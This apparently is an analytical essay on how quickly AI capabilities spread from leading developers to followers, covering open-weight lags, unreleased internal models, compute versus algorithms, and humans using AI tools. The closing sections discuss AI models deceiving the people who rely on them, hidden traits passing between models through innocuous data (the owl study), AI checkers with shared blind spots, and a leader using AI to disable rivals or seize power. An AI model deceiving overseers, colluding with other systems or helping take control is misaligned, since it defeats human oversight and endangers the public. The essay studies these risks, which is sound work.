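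Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, works partly because those answers are unusually good data, and good data greatly reduces the computation training needs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the public datasets and public model designs of 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, while better designs cut it 3.7-fold. But training a model only to copy another's answers doesn't train it to surpass them, so a follower needs methods of its own to overtake the leader.

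Developers who start from the same literature and use similar chips often make the same discovery independently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s, so two proofs on one day suggest that both companies' models became good enough at about the same time. However, OpenAI could have had its proof for weeks and published it only when Anthropic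 did.

Just knowing that something is possible can also help others do it. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later and published its method.

Capabilities can spread more slowly even when everyone knows roughly what the leader has done. The blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic took a year longer to get the same training method working at scale. But METR credits most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. If nostalgebraist is right, the case supports both sides of the argument, because the method took a long time to spread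 and the follower then overtook the leader.

### How far behind the followers are

The gap between open-weight models and the best commercial ones is the easiest to measure, because outsiders can test both. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a publicly available commercial model had matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of many benchmarks. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

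Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average for 2026 at four months on its general index, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. In cybersecurity, it found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open-weight models matched commercial models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed in cybersecurity but widened slightly overall.

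Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, or similar ones, which raises its score more than its general ability. If followers do this more than leaders, the true lag is longer than the shortest published estimates.

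Scores also bunch together when a test becomes too easy for the models. On a set of four benchmarks, SemiAnalysis gave the open-weight Llama 2 a score of 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7. By December 2024, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had 94.1 and GPT-4o had 95.5. Open-weight models did improve, but part of the narrowing may be due to easy questions.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
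|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Index of many benchmarks, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

### Turning months into a gap in capability

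A lag in months does not by itself show how large a capability gap is. Three months meant little in the history of steam engines, but it can mean a lot in a field that changes every week. If some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader is ahead of the follower by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, now double about every 3.6 months. In 2025 METR put the doubling time for the previous six years at about seven months. The table shows the gap for those two rates and for a hypothetical doubling every month:

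| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 6.5 months | 1.9 times | 3.5 times | 91 times |

These figures are only illustrative, because they combine lags from one kind of test with doubling times from another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) avoids this by estimating both from METR's data. Its lag of 4.4 months and doubling time of 5.5 months imply that the best closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can, though this doesn't mean they are 1.74 times as powerful.

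Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supports open software, also found that the time horizons of open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in about eleven months. Such extrapolations have a poor record, though. In mid-2026 Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking gap on one index and projected that it would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had also averaged 18 benchmarks, on which the lag had stayed at just under five months.

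When progress speeds up, followers who stay the same number of months behind the leader fall further behind in capability. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before, so the same lag in months now amounts to almost twice as many points.

If AI speeds up everyone's research, the lag might shrink, but only the part spent on research. Suppose a follower's three-month lag consists of one month of research and two months of waiting for chips and training runs. Suppose also that AI makes research 3.6 times as fast for everybody, so that time horizons double every month. The follower's research then takes just over a week, but the waiting still takes two months. The lag falls from 3 months to 2.3, while the gap in time horizons rises from a factor of 1.8 to almost 5.

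### Models that stay inside the company

All these lags start from the day a commercial model became public, but companies use their models before releasing them and may never release some. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gave outsiders a rare view of the difference between public and internal models. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, scores 179.4 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, and an internal model from November scores 186.3.

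*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) uses a trend of 29 points a year in METR's graph of Anthropic's models. At that rate, the difference puts the internal model just under three months ahead of the public one. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5.1 has 174.6 points on Anthropic's index. If Kimi would also score 174.6 there, it is almost 12 points behind the internal model, or nearly five months at the same rate.

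OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has 176.4 points, so it seems to be only about five weeks behind Anthropic's best public model. The gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up but tested OpenAI's as customers get them. OpenAI has a stronger unreleased model too, for which Anthropic had no score. These rough figures suggest that the gap between the leading companies is smaller than the gap between what either company has and what the public can use.

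The gap between the models AI companies use internally and those they release may grow. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released, and that some want to reserve future ones for internal use. The companies might then sell particular products, such as help with scientific problems, without giving customers the model behind them. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

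Keeping a model internal would largely cut off distillation, because followers could not query it. It would do less to stop employees from moving to competitors and nothing to stop independent discovery. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that a developer gains little by withholding a model with dangerous hacking skills, because open-weight models were catching up anyway. This is right if open-weight models stay only a few months behind. But followers have kept the lag short partly by learning from released models, so it could grow if the leaders stopped releasing them, and nobody knows by how much.

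Companies already withhold other information. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing how much computation its training runs use would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. User feedback is another advantage that rivals find hard to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead in one area by training directly on this feedback. A developer who only releases weights for others to run sees little of it.

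A leader can also shorten its own lead. In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is nearly half of Kimi's 93-day lag, so a company that slows down alone for safety soon has a smaller lead.

### Whether algorithms spread more easily than chips

Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and more computing power, which spread in different ways. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Several American laws apply their strictest duties only above that number. The disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more, as a reader objected in the discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Even so,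 better algorithms evidently produced much of the progress that outsiders had attributed to scale.

Algorithms should spread more easily than chips. An employee can remember an algorithm, and copying it costs nothing, while advanced chips come from a handful of factories and the United States restricts their export. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to repeat what another developer has done. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a faster rate, with the training computation needed to match an existing model falling 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This higher estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that were trained with unusually large amounts of computation for their results.

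Even if the computation needed to reach a given capability falls quickly, a follower needs a substantial share of the leader's training computation to stay within a few months. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's computation matches the leader's current model after about two years and seven months if the requirement falls sixfold a year, or a little over a year if it falls 60-fold. To be only three months behind, it needs 64 per cent of the leader's computation in the first case and 36 per cent in the second.

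Some algorithms also do little for followers with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A university laboratory would gain little from copying this design. A company with a tenth of the leader's computation would get most of the benefit, so such algorithms mainly give large developers an advantage over everyone else.

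Algorithms usually spread more easily than hardware, but secrecy can reverse this. A follower can see that a rival has built a data centre, and can buy chips of its own if it has the money and the law allows it. It can't simply buy a secret algorithm, because it doesn't know what the algorithm is. The more progress depends on algorithms, the more a leader can gain by keeping them secret.

Computing power also matters after training. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for producing training data. They also need it to run the finished model, so a model's owner can remain much more powerful than a thief who copies it, even though both then have equally capable AI. If the thief has a tenth of the owner's chips, the owner can run ten times as many copies.

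Nobody is currently close to a monopoly on chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies, some of which rent it to anyone who pays.

The conditions that help rivals reach parity also make AI harder to control. backslashN worries that international agreements which rely on monitoring large computer clusters will fail if dangerous models need less computation than the monitors look for. Wide diffusion gives states, companies and criminals alike abilities close to the leader's. Rough parity restrains people who have something to lose, but it works less well where an attacker can stay anonymous.

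### A lead that feeds on itself

A software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, could make even a short lag very important. Suppose that two companies' software improves along the same path, but one company is three months behind. The first doubling in efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. After a year, the leader's software is 1.2 times as efficient as the follower's. After 45 months, if neither has reached a limit, the leader's software is 5.3 times as efficient, although the follower is still three months behind. In practice the lag could also grow, because the leader would have better AI systems to do its research.

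Once the leader reaches a limit, however, the follower reaches it three months later and the gap disappears. Such a lead is very large but short. It lasts only if the leader uses those months to do something the follower cannot later undo, such as disabling the follower's computers or taking control of a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group with exclusive access to far better AI could seize power in this way, even if the AI had no aims of its own.

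The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which is reassuring up to a point. Soviet physicists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, gave them details of the design. Some Americans proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but the government did not. It had few bombs and would have faced a long war against a very large army. An AI developer, or its AI, might have an easier way to stop its rivals.

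### People with AI tools

Even if all these channels keep working and no AI system gets far ahead of the others, people will still have the same brains. But Grace argues that AI agents, which pursue goals of their own, should be compared with people who have up-to-date AI tools. An agent that makes pictures would be far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. If people always have tools as good as the agents' abilities, the agents may never be overwhelmingly better at anything important.

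She lists some advantages that an agent would keep. If training a system to be that capable always produces an agent, there may be no equivalent tool. An agent also knows the final goal at every step, unlike a tool that does one part of a job. And people use their own abilities more smoothly than they use tools. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic will use it all day in shops, where others won't bother to get out a calculator. But everybody uses a calculator for a mortgage, so this advantage matters most in small, quick decisions. It matters in large decisions too when a conflict moves too fast for people to consult anything.

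Grace adds that people have a reason to prefer tools even where agents are somewhat better, because people can't be sure what an agent wants. An employer might reasonably choose a person with a tool over a faster agent for work where a betrayal would do serious damage. Competition weakens this preference as the agents' advantage grows.

Chess tests her comparison. A grandmaster loses badly to a good program, but in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, nearly all games between the best players end in draws. Anyone with a laptop can compete with the best program in the world. People still contributed something in 2005, when two American amateurs won an online tournament that allowed computer help. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had programs because they were better at using several programs together. Today a player who overrules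 a program usually makes the position worse, so people keep up with chess programs by following the recommendations of other programs.

### What people learn from superhuman programs

Tools can also improve people's own abilities. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The yearly median of the resulting quality index stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2 until 2015, but was above 0.7 from 2018 to 2021.

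The players also tried new moves more often, and their new moves were better than before. This makes it less likely that they were only repeating sequences memorised from a program, though they surely did some of that too. The timing fits the diffusion reply well. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, but Google DeepMind never released it. Leela Zero, an open-source program that players could run at home to analyse any position, appeared in late 2017.

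The Go players had to work out for themselves why the program's moves were good. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such reasons more directly. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns corresponding to particular ideas about a position. They kept only ideas that were unusual in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four of the world's leading grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated the ideas, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the second set.

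Four players are too few to show how much people can learn this way. The researchers also discarded ideas that another program could not learn from examples, and those ideas may account for some of AlphaZero's strength. People in both studies remained far weaker than the programs. After several years of practice with superhuman programs, professional Go players were clearly better than their predecessors but still had no realistic chance against a good program in an even game.

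### Tools that people cannot check

Relying on a tool for an ability is different from having the ability oneself. A correspondence chess player can safely follow a chess program because the program has no goals beyond the game. Someone who follows an AI's advice about a war or an election has to trust that the AI's goal is to help them win. If the AI has a different goal, greater ability makes it more dangerous. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

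This matters less where people can check the result. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean, a program that verifies each step mechanically. Mathematicians who trust Lean, and who have made sure that it is checking the right statement, can get the full benefit of an ability they lack without having to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A fixed set of tests is a weaker check on a program, which can pass every test and still contain a hidden flaw. Most plans for a negotiation or a campaign cannot be tested until people carry them out.

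People could ask one AI to check another. Suppose a plan contains a hidden trap, and each of two other systems has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. Both will miss it one time in a hundred if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spots. The spread of capabilities tends to produce shared blind spots, because systems trained on each other's outputs, or built from the same open weights, are likely to fail together.

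Rival AI systems might share aims. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a language model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists, and the copy came to prefer owls too, although the lists mentioned no animals. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. A company that trains its own model from scratch may therefore avoid it, but one that adapts a rival's open-weight model may not. Having several equally capable AI systems gives people little protection if the systems would all side against them.

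Another option is to rely on older models that people have had time to study. If people need a year to decide whether a model is trustworthy, and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the models they can trust will always be limited to tasks about a tenth as long as those the newest models can do. This would be true even if every model were released on the day it was finished.
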